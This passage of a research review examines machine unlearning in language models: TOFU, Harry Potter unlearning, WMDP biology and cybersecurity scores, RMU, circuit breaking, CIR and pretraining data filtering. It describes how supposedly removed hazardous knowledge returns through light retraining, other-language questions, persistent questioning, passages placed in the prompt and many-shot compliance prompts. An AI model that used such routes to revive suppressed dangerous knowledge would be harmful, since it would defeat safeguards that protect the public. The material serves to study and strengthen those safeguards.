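with each probability adjusted for length. A model that knows the answer tends to have a low ratio. The test collects the ratios from the unlearned model and from the retain model, and finds the widest gap between their two cumulative distributions (a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test). The resulting p-value is the score, called forget quality. A low value means that the two models are easy to tell apart. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced NPO, counts anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

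A forget quality of 0.99 means that the test found no sign of a difference, not that 99% of the knowledge has gone. A test with fewer questions can miss larger differences. By Maini and colleagues' formula, the 40 questions about two authors produce a p-value below 0.05 only if the widest gap exceeds about 0.30. With the 400 questions about 20 authors, a gap of about 0.10 is enough. A model that writes gibberish can also score well, because it assigns similarly tiny probabilities to true and false answers. Maini and colleagues therefore report forget quality alongside model utility, a combined score for the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

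None of the four simple methods tested did well. When the forget set contained two invented authors, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05. With more authors, some models reached a high forget quality but were unusable by then. These results cast some doubt on the idea that isolated knowledge can be removed cleanly.

As gradient difference removed ten authors from Llama-2-7B, scores on the retained authors fell sharply, scores on real authors fell less, and scores on general facts hardly changed. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge of neighbouring subjects is entangled. But the model had learned about the retained and forgotten authors in the same fine-tuning, from questions in the same style, which could also explain the sharp fall. The difference between real authors and general facts is better evidence of entanglement, because the model learned both in pretraining.

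TOFU has become the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025), so its quirks affect much of what researchers believe about unlearning.

### Replacing Harry with Jon

A few months before TOFU appeared, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7b-chat. They rejected gradient ascent because most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. If Harry introduces himself and training penalizes the model for predicting his name, the model may unlearn what "my name is" means. Lowering the probability of "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend would also make "Hermione" the most likely answer.

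"Who's Harry Potter?" estimated, for every word in the books, what a model that had never read them would have predicted. The first method used a dictionary. GPT-4 picked out about 1,500 distinctive terms and suggested a generic replacement for each, so that Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy", Quidditch became "Skyball" and Harry became "Jon". The model's predictions for the altered passage then became its training targets for the original. In effect, the model learned to continue a sentence about Harry as if it were about Jon.

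Their second way was to train a copy of the model further on the books and see which words became more likely. With v for the scores a model gives to all possible next words, they calculated

v_generic = v_baseline − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline),

with α set to 5. Suppose the score for "Ron" is 10 in the baseline and 12 in the reinforced copy. Its generic score is then 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, while a word whose score did not rise keeps its old value. In the full method, the baseline scores come from the altered passage, so the two estimates work together. Using only the reinforced copy removed far too little. The dictionary alone could match the full method's forgetting, but it did more damage to general performance.

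The final training took about one hour of graphics processor time, compared with 184,000 hours for pretraining the model. On 300 prompts that alluded to the books, a familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell only from 0.577 to 0.557, and the drops on six other general tests were similarly small. None of the seven tests covers other novels, so they give little evidence about whether the model also lost related knowledge.

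Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks. For example, the model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They suspected that these remnants came from material outside their forget set, and they released the model so that others could look for more. They also doubted that the method would work as well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names and more abstract ideas. A similar method did work on invented people. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) replaced the names of TOFU's invented authors and their books, and achieved the best forget quality in its comparison without using a retain set.

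### What the Harry Potter model still knew

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, asked the released model ten questions. Two replies named Harry Potter, and others came close, including one with a villain called Voldemar. The model also explained correctly that "muggle" is a word for non-magical people in the Harry Potter books, but attributed the books to Terry Pratchett. Ten questions are enough to show that the model had not forgotten everything, but too few to estimate how often it reveals what it still knows. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that a model that had apparently unlearned basic facts about Harry, Dumbledore and Snape easily gave them when asked in Russian.

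Repetition may explain these leaks better than entanglement does. A model has learned the same things about Harry Potter many times, in several languages, from texts that no forget set fully covers. Either repetition or entanglement could leave traces, and the leaks alone aren't enough to tell which one did.

### Switching off Harry Potter features

Ablation, which means switching off part of a model, tests more directly whether the model stores its knowledge of Harry Potter separately. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. Many of these directions, called features, are active mainly when the text concerns a recognisable subject. An experiment on Gemma-2-2b, a two-billion-parameter Google model, switched off features related to Harry Potter one at a time, in an early, a late or the last layer.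 GPT-4 then graded the model's familiarity with the books from 0 to 1.

| Feature switched off | Familiarity with Harry Potter | Loss on web text | Loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.177 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Layer 3 | 0.010 | 2.93 | 3.19 |
| Layer 20 | 0.008 | 2.88 | 3.59 |
| Layer 25 (last) | 0.012 | 2.77 | 3.22 |

Familiarity with the series of novels fell by about 95% in every case, but the model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. On web text, loss rose enough that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by 28% to 39%.

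One possible reason is that switching off the features removed more than Harry Potter. The automatic label for the one in layer 3 mentions Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, and the labels for the other two refer to characters and plots in general. The autoencoder could also be a cause, because it never reproduces a hidden state perfectly. The results don't include a run with the autoencoder in place and every feature left on to check this. And since the model's replies were poor even before the ablation, some of the lost familiarity may just be worse writing.

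### Names that return without being taught

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on related text could bring back forgotten knowledge that the text doesn't contain. In their TOFU test, they used gradient ascent to remove ten authors from Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. They then trained it on some of the forgotten questions, leaving out any that mentioned a particular book by each author, and checked whether the model produced those titles again. In a Harry Potter test, they did the same with passages that never mention Hermione Granger.

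After light unlearning, the missing words returned in more than 70% of cases in both tests. Deeper unlearning made them harder to recover. More retraining didn't always recover more of them, and in the TOFU test the success rate eventually fell. The Harry Potter result comes from a slightly artificial model, since Hu and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on the novels, questions and fan discussions. Some of the recovered knowledge may have come from that fine-tuning, and such knowledge tends to behave differently from facts learned only in pretraining.

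They attributed the return to correlation and tested this in a simpler setting. They trained a model to memorise lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared one, three, five or seven times. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on the parts of the lists that stop at "Anthony". After the longest retraining, the pair returned in 0% of tests when it had appeared once in the original lists, 23% when it had appeared three times, 97% for five times and 100% for seven.

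In this experiment, the missing name clearly came back faster when the tie was stronger. But a pair that appears seven times is also better learned than a pair that appears once, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the tie from the effect of better learning. Both names were also in the forget set, so the result concerns ties among the targets, while the entanglement hypothesis is mainly about ties to retained knowledge.

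### Shared topic or shared wording?

In February 2026, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* argued that the sentence structure of the retraining text matters more than its topic. It began with BLUR, a later benchmark from several of the researchers behind the 2024 study. In BLUR, retraining on more relevant text had restored more of the forgotten knowledge. But the sets of relevant and irrelevant text differed in size, and one pass through a larger set updates the weights more times, so relevance and amount of training had varied together.

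When every set got the same number of updates and was judged by its best result at any point, relevant text lost most of its advantage. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text worked about as well as descriptions of Harry. Counting the best result is fairer than stopping at an arbitrary point, but it can hide differences in how quickly the knowledge returns. Because the score measures word overlap with the original model's replies, some of it may come from a damaged model regaining its fluency.

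The paper's main experiment uses TOFU. It removed ten authors from Llama-2-7b-chat by gradient ascent, NPO or a third method called SCRUB, and tested whether the model could give an author's full name from details such as the place and date of birth. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. The paper measures similarity between two sentences s₁ and s₂ as

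similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits that turn s₁ into s₂) ÷ (length of the longer sentence).

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions about different authors and 0.23 for those about the same authors. Under all three methods, the questions about different authors brought back more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, only they brought back any, even though the questions about the same authors contain the missing names.

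But the two sets also differ in the task they give the model. The questions about different authors give it practice at working from biographical details to a name, which is what the test requires. The questions about the same authors already include the name, so the model only has to repeat it. The experiment shows that questions about the same author are not enough to bring a name back, but it can't show whether names return because of the shared wording or the shared task.

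Another experiment in the paper comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. Before unlearning, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rephrased the forget-set questions in many ways, which kept their meaning but lowered their similarity to the second retraining set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rephrased questions, retraining brought back no names. The paper's explanation is that ordinary unlearning mostly suppresses stock phrases such as "the full name of the author is" and affects the names less, so when retraining restores the phrases, the names return too. Measurements of the loss on each kind of word support this. But the rephrased questions also made the model forget faster, so it had forgotten more deeply after the same number of steps. Hu and colleagues had already found that deeper forgetting is harder to reverse.

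The reply seriously weakens the claim that shared topic brings the knowledge back in TOFU. It is weaker evidence against a role for related meaning in general, because the most effective retraining questions were close to the test in both meaning and form. Some of Hu and colleagues' results fit both views. In their experiment with first names, English text that ended in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, but Japanese text with the same ending did so only 9% of the time, no better than gibberish. A list of English women's names did so 20% of the time. A shared name seems to have helped only when the text around it was also familiar.

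Similar wording between questions, rather than entanglement between authors, may also explain some of the collateral loss in TOFU. Rephrasing the forget set raised the average score after unlearning from 0.16 to 0.31 on retained authors and from 0.40 to 0.49 on real authors, while the score on general facts stayed at about 0.61. However, the model needed fewer steps to forget the rephrased questions, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

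### High scores, leaking answers

Newer methods pass TOFU's own test easily. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied six of them to one copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that had learned all 200 authors. Microsoft Research presented the results on 30 November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. Two of the methods work through the prompt, not the weights, and their forget quality dropped almost to zero when the number of authors rose to 20. The other four change the weights: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers.

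Gupta and colleagues then questioned these four models, in eight styles, about two authors the models were supposed to have forgotten. A second model rewrote any question that failed, and a third scored how much of the correct answer each reply revealed. Any score above 0.2 out of 1 counted as a leak.

| Method | Forget quality | Replies that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
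| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that standard tests miss knowledge that persistent questioning can recover. In one clear case, a model still correctly named the French literary prize that an invented author had won, which nobody could have guessed.

The percentages are harder to interpret, because the study doesn't report how often a model that never learned about these authors would "leak". That rate could be well above zero. Llama-2-7B's answers already had a word overlap of 0.36 with the correct ones before Maini and colleagues taught it anything about the authors, and the judging model's scores closely followed word overlap. Some answers are also easy to guess. The study's main example of a leak is that an author with the surname Al-Kuwaiti comes from Kuwait City. When a person checked ten replies, the automatic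 verdict was right on seven. Two of the three errors were wrong answers counted as leaks, including one that gave the wrong jobs for both of an author's parents.

The missing baseline, how often an untaught model leaks, could change the conclusion considerably. If an untaught model never leaked, NPO would have removed 17% of the leakage. If it leaked 60% of the time, NPO would have removed more than half of the leakage that unlearning could remove.

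Direct questions also produced leaks in 77.5% to 82.5% of replies, so the leaks don't seem to depend mainly on clever questioning. The main contrast may therefore be between measuring the probabilities of fixed answers and measuring what the model writes. With only 40 questions, fairly large differences can also fail to show up in the p-value.

Translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases, a much lower rate than for the Russian questions about Harry Potter, perhaps because the model had learned about the invented authors only in English. But the translated test used word overlap, which may miss correct answers in another script, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

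The questions that leaked most under one method were mostly not the ones that leaked most under another, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.29. If entanglement with the model's other knowledge made some facts much harder to remove, the methods should have agreed more. TOFU may be a poor test of this, since its invented authors all have about equally few connections.

### Are invented people a fair substitute?

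Maini and colleagues deliberately used knowledge from fine-tuning so that they could control exactly how often each author appeared in the training data and compare unlearned models with one never trained on those authors. They argue that people who use a right to be forgotten will mostly be private individuals who appear in few documents, so an obscure novelist would represent them better than a celebrity or Harry Potter.

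But even an obscure real person should be harder to remove from a model than a TOFU author. The model learned about the real person in pretraining, perhaps from a local news story that also mentions a town, an employer and several relatives, and no list of 20 questions covers everything in the training data about them. A TOFU forget set contains everything the model learned about its authors, in almost the same form in which the model learned it. A high score on TOFU is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on real people.

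A low score is more informative, but it can also mislead. The invented authors all have similar biographies and similarly worded questions, so unlearning some of them tends to damage knowledge of the others, and retraining on some can restore knowledge of the rest. Knowledge about real people comes in more varied wording and may be less prone to these effects.

Comparing TOFU with Harry Potter does not test the entanglement hypothesis either, because the two differ in repetition as well as in their links to other knowledge. Hu and colleagues ran similar tests on both, but with different models and unlearning methods. A better test would use invented people who differ only in how closely their lives are tied to knowledge the model should keep, with each person mentioned equally often and in equally varied wording.

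## Biosecurity knowledge

Maini and colleagues could cover everything they taught a model about an invented author in 20 questions, but no such list could cover virology. The knowledge that worries biosecurity researchers comes from thousands of papers and builds on school biology that a model should keep. If entanglement matters, this knowledge should be hard to remove and quick to return, and removing it should damage what the model knows about related biology. Researchers have tried to remove it from finished models and have also trained models that never learned it, so the two approaches can be compared.

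### What WMDP measures

Academics and technical consultants wrote the 3,668 questions in WMDP, 1,273 of them about biology, at a cost of more than $200,000. They asked about facts that lead up to the most dangerous knowledge, lie close to it or form one component of it, because a public list of questions asking for that knowledge directly would itself be a hazard. The topics range from the history of biological weapons to viral vectors, which are also used in gene therapy.

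A high WMDP score therefore doesn't mean that a model can help someone do harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* notes that the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary sequence of steps. A low score is more informative, since a model that lacks even these proxy facts probably lacks the more dangerous ones too. A little direct evidence supports this, though it comes from only one model and one unlearning method. The question writers withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

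### RMU and the neighbouring subjects

The unlearning method, RMU, scrambles a model's hidden states on forget-set text. The table shows RMU's original results as the percentage of questions answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%. MMLU, the broad exam, includes separate tests on virology and college biology.

| Model | WMDP biology | Virology | College biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
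| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU was a clear advance in early 2024. On Zephyr-7B, an older method called SCRUB reduced the WMDP biology score only to 43.8% and lowered the model's college biology score by 14.6 points, three times as much as RMU did.

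RMU did the most damage to subjects close to its target. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 27.4 points above guessing in virology, and afterwards only 0.9. In college biology it kept 38.2 of its 43.1 points above guessing. The overall MMLU score fell by only one point, so the near-total loss of virology is barely visible in it.

The entanglement hypothesis predicts this pattern of collateral loss, but two details complicate the interpretation. WMDP contains many virology questions, so some of the virology the model lost was arguably part of the target. The retain set also contained few examples of the biology that RMU was meant to preserve, because the method worked best with general Wikipedia text. Closely related text worked less well, which suggests that the two kinds of biology overlap.

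Early tests also suggested that the knowledge was gone. Linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's hidden states, did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. An automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer failed after 2,500 steps, although fewer than 50 had been enough with the original model. Both tests depend on what the model computes when it reads a question, which RMU scrambles, so they could miss facts still stored in the layers RMU leaves unchanged. *The WMDP Benchmark* acknowledged that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it, and researchers later restored most of the answers with light further training.

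### Leaving the material out of training

The alternative is to keep the model from ever learning the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion contained a larger share of academic and instructional writing. One model learned from all of the data, and the others from filtered versions of it.

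The filtering had up to two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had extracted from the papers in WMDP's forget set. In the second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents checked the flagged documents and let harmless ones through.

The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and deleted every suspect document, which came to 8.42% of documents in the first phase of training and 9.36% in the last. The "weak" filter did the same in the first phase, which covered 500 billion tokens, but used the classifier in the last, where it deleted 4.96%. The filtered models repeated a small part of their data so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens. Even with the classifier in both phases, filtering would have added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

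In a test on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of those on the target subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject. More than a third of the test documents were on target, a far higher share than on the web, so most of the roughly 34 million documents deleted from the first phase were probably harmless.

Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. The table gives accuracy in percent. PIQA and HellaSwag test everyday reasoning, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

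| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, cloze | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

The average over the four general tests fell by about half a point with the strong filter and rose by almost two points with the weak one. Nearly all of that rise comes from LAMBADA, which is not enough to conclude that removing virology text makes a model better at completing sentences. The 1.4-point gap between the two filters on the multiple-choice biology questions is also too small to mean much, because the test has 868 questions and each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

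O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately, and left out MMLU's virology questions because they overlap too much with WMDP. They describe filtering's effect on general abilities, a group of tests that includes the biology test, as minor. They claim no net loss only for subjects outside biology, so filtering may have slightly lowered the biology scores.

Much of the model's knowledge of ordinary biology survived the deletion of tens of millions of documents. The damage should have been far greater if that knowledge had depended on the same documents as the specialist facts. It probably survived because it is repeated so often. Countless textbooks, exam questions and web pages cover what a mitochondrion does, and most of them don't contain two terms from a virologist's vocabulary. The specialist facts depend logically on general biology, but the two seem to share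 relatively few training texts.

### Why the two question formats disagree

The filters look much more effective in the cloze format than in multiple choice. In the multiple-choice format, the model sees the question with all four options and picks a letter. In the cloze format, it never sees the options together. The experimenter takes each possible answer a in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it as a continuation of the question, with a correction for length:

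score(a) = (1 ÷ number of tokens in a) × log P(a | question).

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

Seeing the options together lets a model exploit clues that have nothing to do with biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. When they gave three larger language models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right, almost a third of the total. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions, and the multiple-choice scores in the table are based on the remaining 868.

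The removed questions had inflated every model's score. The unfiltered model answered 73% of them correctly but only 43% of the remaining questions, and even the strongly filtered model answered 49% of the removed ones correctly. Some shortcuts must remain, because questions that only two of the three models could guess stayed in the test.

The filters look much more effective in the cloze format than in multiple choice. In multiple choice, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing, and the filters eliminated between 42% and 50% of that margin. In the cloze format, the margin was 11 points, and the weak filter eliminated 84% of it and the strong filter all of it. This might be because a filtered model can use general biology to rule out implausible options in multiple choice, while the cloze format doesn't show the options. But the cloze format is also harder. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct,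 a much better model, scored 72% on the full multiple-choice test and 46% on the cloze version. A model may therefore know something about the subject even if its cloze score is near chance.

O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice texts that had passed the list of terms. Both improved by about two points and the gap between them stayed the same, so the filtered models were not simply worse at multiple-choice tests.

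A failed experiment shows that WMDP scores can be a loose measure of what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite the biology papers with false facts, then added them to the last phase of training to try to make the filtered models more resistant. Training on these papers often raised the models' WMDP scores instead. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the style of the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

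### Further training on the filtered models

To see whether filtering lasts longer than unlearning, O'Brien and colleagues compared it with circuit breaking, which they chose because an earlier comparison had found it the hardest such method to undo. Like RMU, it works on hidden states, but it has no fixed target and simply pushes them away from wherever they were before, until they are at right angles to their old direction. With h_new and h_old for the hidden states after and before, the loss is roughly

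L = average over forget-set tokens of max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) + α · average over retain-set tokens of ‖h_new − h_old‖.

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model at six of its 32 layers. At first the result looked about as good as filtering, slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the cloze ones.

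They then trained both kinds of model further on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles not selected for biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped suppressing the answers, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

The filtered models serve as a control. Training them on the same WikiText articles did not improve their WMDP scores, so the articles can't have taught the circuit-broken model the answers, and it must have stored them all along. Few unlearning experiments distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge this clearly, because few researchers can afford to train a second model on data that excludes the material.

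In a harsher test, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the biology papers in WMDP's forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods applied after training. None of the ten studies they reviewed had used more than 3,000 steps.

The forget set includes papers that the test questions came from, so a filtered model that improves under this training is probably learning the facts for the first time. Its progress provides the baseline for relearning speed that Deeb and Roger had found lacking, though only for one subject. The baseline may overstate how long learning takes in other cases, because the filters also removed a great deal of harmless text with the same vocabulary. A filtered model may have to learn what the technical terms mean before it can learn the facts.

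O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands. They think the greater obstacle would be finding enough good text to train on.

Specialist biology can evidently be kept out of a model with little loss of general knowledge, but it is much harder to remove permanently once the model has learned it. Entanglement may not explain the difference, because a method that only suppresses facts lets later training recover them whether or not other knowledge depends on them. To isolate the effect of entanglement, researchers would have to compare biological facts that differ in how closely they are tied to the rest of the subject, and none of these experiments did that.

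### A passage placed in front of the model

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the abstract along with the question.

Data filtering removes facts, but a model learns to read from all its training text, so a filtered model can still find the relevant sentence in a passage, match it to a question and fill in the background from ordinary biology. The hidden states for the passage carry the information missing from the weights. The result also confirms that the models kept enough general biology to understand specialist writing.

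Circuit breaking has the opposite strengths. When it was added to a filtered model, the model failed these questions even with the answer in the prompt, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of any text on the subject, wherever the information comes from. But further training can remove that protection. When O'Brien and colleagues combined further training with a passage in the prompt, none of the models they tested resisted, including those with both safeguards.

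The gap could be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could give trusted researchers a filtered model and a database of specialist papers, and withhold the database from everyone else.

### Damage to shared representations

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) argue that knowledge comes back after unlearning because ordinary methods mostly damage representations that the target shares with harmless text. The model fails to produce the unwanted answer because these shared representations are broken. Later training on almost any related text repairs them, and the answer returns.

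Their simplest example uses a one-billion-parameter Llama model and the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". The model could become less likely to end the sentence with "Paris" in many ways. For example, it could lose the fact itself, the meaning of "capital", or the habit of putting an answer after "is".

The overlap follows from how training changes weights. For a single token, the change to a weight matrix is proportional to the product of two vectors, the activation a that enters the layer and the gradient g, which records how the layer's output should change:

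ΔW ∝ g aᵀ.

The similarity between the changes for two facts is therefore

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = cos(g₁, g₂) · cos(a₁, a₂).

If two sentences produce similar activations and gradients, a change aimed at one also affects the other. Sondej and Yang found that the change for "The capital of France is Paris" overlapped 84% with the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", but only about 8% with changes for unrelated facts, such as which element diamond contains. The overlap with the Russian version of the Paris sentence was only 16%, so unlearning a fact in English may affect a similar English fact much more than the same fact in another language. These percentages measure the overlap between changes, not how much the model forgot.

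Their method, CIR, removes the shared part of the activations before it calculates the change. For example, the made-up activations (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9, almost entirely because of the first number. Without it, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. CIR similarly removes directions that are common across the forget-set texts, assuming that whatever many of the texts share is not specific to any one fact. It then applies a loss much like that of circuit breaking, but to the outputs of the MLP layers, where the facts are thought to be stored.

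Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. After unlearning all the facts, they retrained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the rest, as Deeb and Roger had done. They stopped CIR as soon as the model's loss on WikiText rose by 0.1%. Circuit breaking and gradient difference achieved almost nothing within that limit, so Sondej and Yang allowed those methods a 3% rise.

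Even so, CIR reduced post-retraining accuracy 80 times as much as circuit breaking did on the biology questions, and 30 times as much on the cybersecurity questions. These ratios are large mainly because circuit breaking achieved so little. No score can fall by more than 100 points, so a factor of 80 means circuit breaking lowered the biology score by at most 1.25 points.

The absolute results are less impressive. Without any training on a retain set, CIR left the model at 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity after retraining, still well above guessing, though the full version did better. Sondej and Yang also compared parts of the method on the cybersecurity questions, again without a retain set. Accuracy after retraining was 57.2% with circuit breaking alone, 43.7% when they removed the shared directions too, and 37.4% when they also moved the loss to the MLP outputs. Removing the shared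 directions accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

Fifty unlearning runs on the cybersecurity questions, using several variants of CIR, support their diagnosis. Each run first lowered accuracy without measurably harming performance on the retain set, then continued after retain-set loss had risen by 0.1%. Retraining reversed much of the drop in accuracy that came after the damage began, but it never raised accuracy above its level at that point.

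This suggests that collateral loss and the return of knowledge, two of the outcomes in the entanglement hypothesis, may both happen because the method changed shared representations instead of the fact. That would also explain why, in Deeb and Roger's experiments, training on one subject brought back answers in another. But all 50 runs used variants of one method on one model, and it isn't clear that the same threshold would separate lasting from temporary unlearning for other methods or models.

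The tests were also small. Sondej and Yang kept only questions with short answers that the model could already answer better than chance, and set some aside for tuning the method. That left 112 biology questions, of which about 22 were available for the final test. These questions are the most fact-like in the benchmark, and a real safeguard would have to cover orders of magnitude more. The retraining was also unlike that of O'Brien and colleagues, who used 300 million tokens of biology papers, so the results don't show whether CIR could match filtering.

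Some of the losses Sondej and Yang tried acted directly on the model's score for the correct word. The best of these was extremely good at stopping the model from producing an answer, but the model could still pick it out from four options. The difference in question format may therefore help explain why Singh and colleagues found so much less recovery than Deeb and Roger.

### Behaviours that don't depend on precise facts

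Filtering seems to work much less well for behaviour than for facts. In two other 2025 studies, teams led by Maini and by Li trained models after removing toxic and otherwise harmful text from the data. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models that had seen the harmful text. Both teams speculated that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

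O'Brien and colleagues tested a filtered 1.7-billion-parameter model from Maini's study. It was only slightly harder to train to comply with harmful requests than its unfiltered counterpart, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of compliance.

In the conference version of their paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) suggest that the difference depends on whether an output requires exact information. A correct answer about a virus does, and that information comes from a small share of the training documents. Being rude or going along with a request doesn't, and a model can learn either behaviour from a few examples in a prompt. They present this as a conjecture, and the evidence on behaviour comes from small models.

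CIR would have a similar problem. It treats whatever is common across many texts as irrelevant to the target, which is reasonable for a rare fact about a virus. Sondej and Yang expect this to fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness or power-seeking, because the representations behind them are often common in ordinary text.

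## Cybersecurity knowledge

Programmers need to know about attacks to write safe software. An introductory course may teach students to check that incoming data fits the memory reserved for it, because attackers can take over programs that skip the check. The same knowledge can be used to patch flaws or to exploit them, which Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives as a reason for wanting developers to be able to switch it off.

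Cybersecurity knowledge should be harder to remove from a model than virology. O'Brien and colleagues could pick out virology papers by their technical terms, but hacking shares much of its vocabulary with programming and networking. Ordinary manuals and bug reports contain warnings about attacks, so the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep appear in the same training texts. The two are also logically linked, since anyone who knows how a program uses memory can work out some of the ways it could go wrong.

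Part of the knowledge to be removed is also a skill. To find a flaw, a person or a model reads code, works out what it does and looks for places where that differs from what the programmer intended. People debug programs in the same way. This skill can make up for missing facts, so a model that no longer knows the name of a type of flaw may still notice one in code it reads.

A claim that a model has unlearned cybersecurity could mean that it no longer answers questions about the subject, or that it can no longer find and exploit security flaws. There is much better evidence for the first than for the second.

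### RMU's scores on security questions

Cybersecurity accounts for 1,987 of WMDP's questions, more than half. The table shows how RMU changed the cybersecurity scores in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Because the models started at different levels, it also shows how much of each model's margin above guessing RMU removed, in both cybersecurity and biology.

| Model | Score on cybersecurity questions (%) | Margin eliminated, cybersecurity | Margin eliminated, biology |
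|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 83% | 84% |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 84% | 89% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 79% | 82% |

By this measure, cybersecurity knowledge was barely harder to remove than biology knowledge. The share removed is slightly lower for all three models, but one point on the test is about 5% of Zephyr's original margin, so small differences mean little. The models also started closer to guessing in cybersecurity. Zephyr began 19 points above guessing there and almost 39 points above it in biology.

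The collateral loss followed the same pattern as in biology. RMU substantially lowered scores on MMLU's computer security questions, as it had on virology, while scores on college computer science changed little. This is only mild evidence that security knowledge can be removed without damaging programming, because the computer science questions are largely about theory, such as algorithms and logic, and a model could still answer them well after becoming worse at fixing a program.

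### Choosing a letter and ranking the answers

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined unlearned models that other researchers had released to find out how each family of methods lowers scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and whether the facts remain in the models. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the study scored 23 unlearned models both by the letter they picked and, much as in the cloze format, by the probability they gave to the full text of each answer. Some models scored close to 25% when they had to pick a letter. When scored by probability, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

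A harmless example shows how the two tests can disagree. Suppose an unlearned model is asked which protocol encrypts web traffic. It might give the letters A to D almost equal probabilities, yet give "HTTPS" four times the probability of any other answer. To pick a letter, the model has to compare the options and then connect the best one to its label. Unlearning can disrupt either step without removing the fact.

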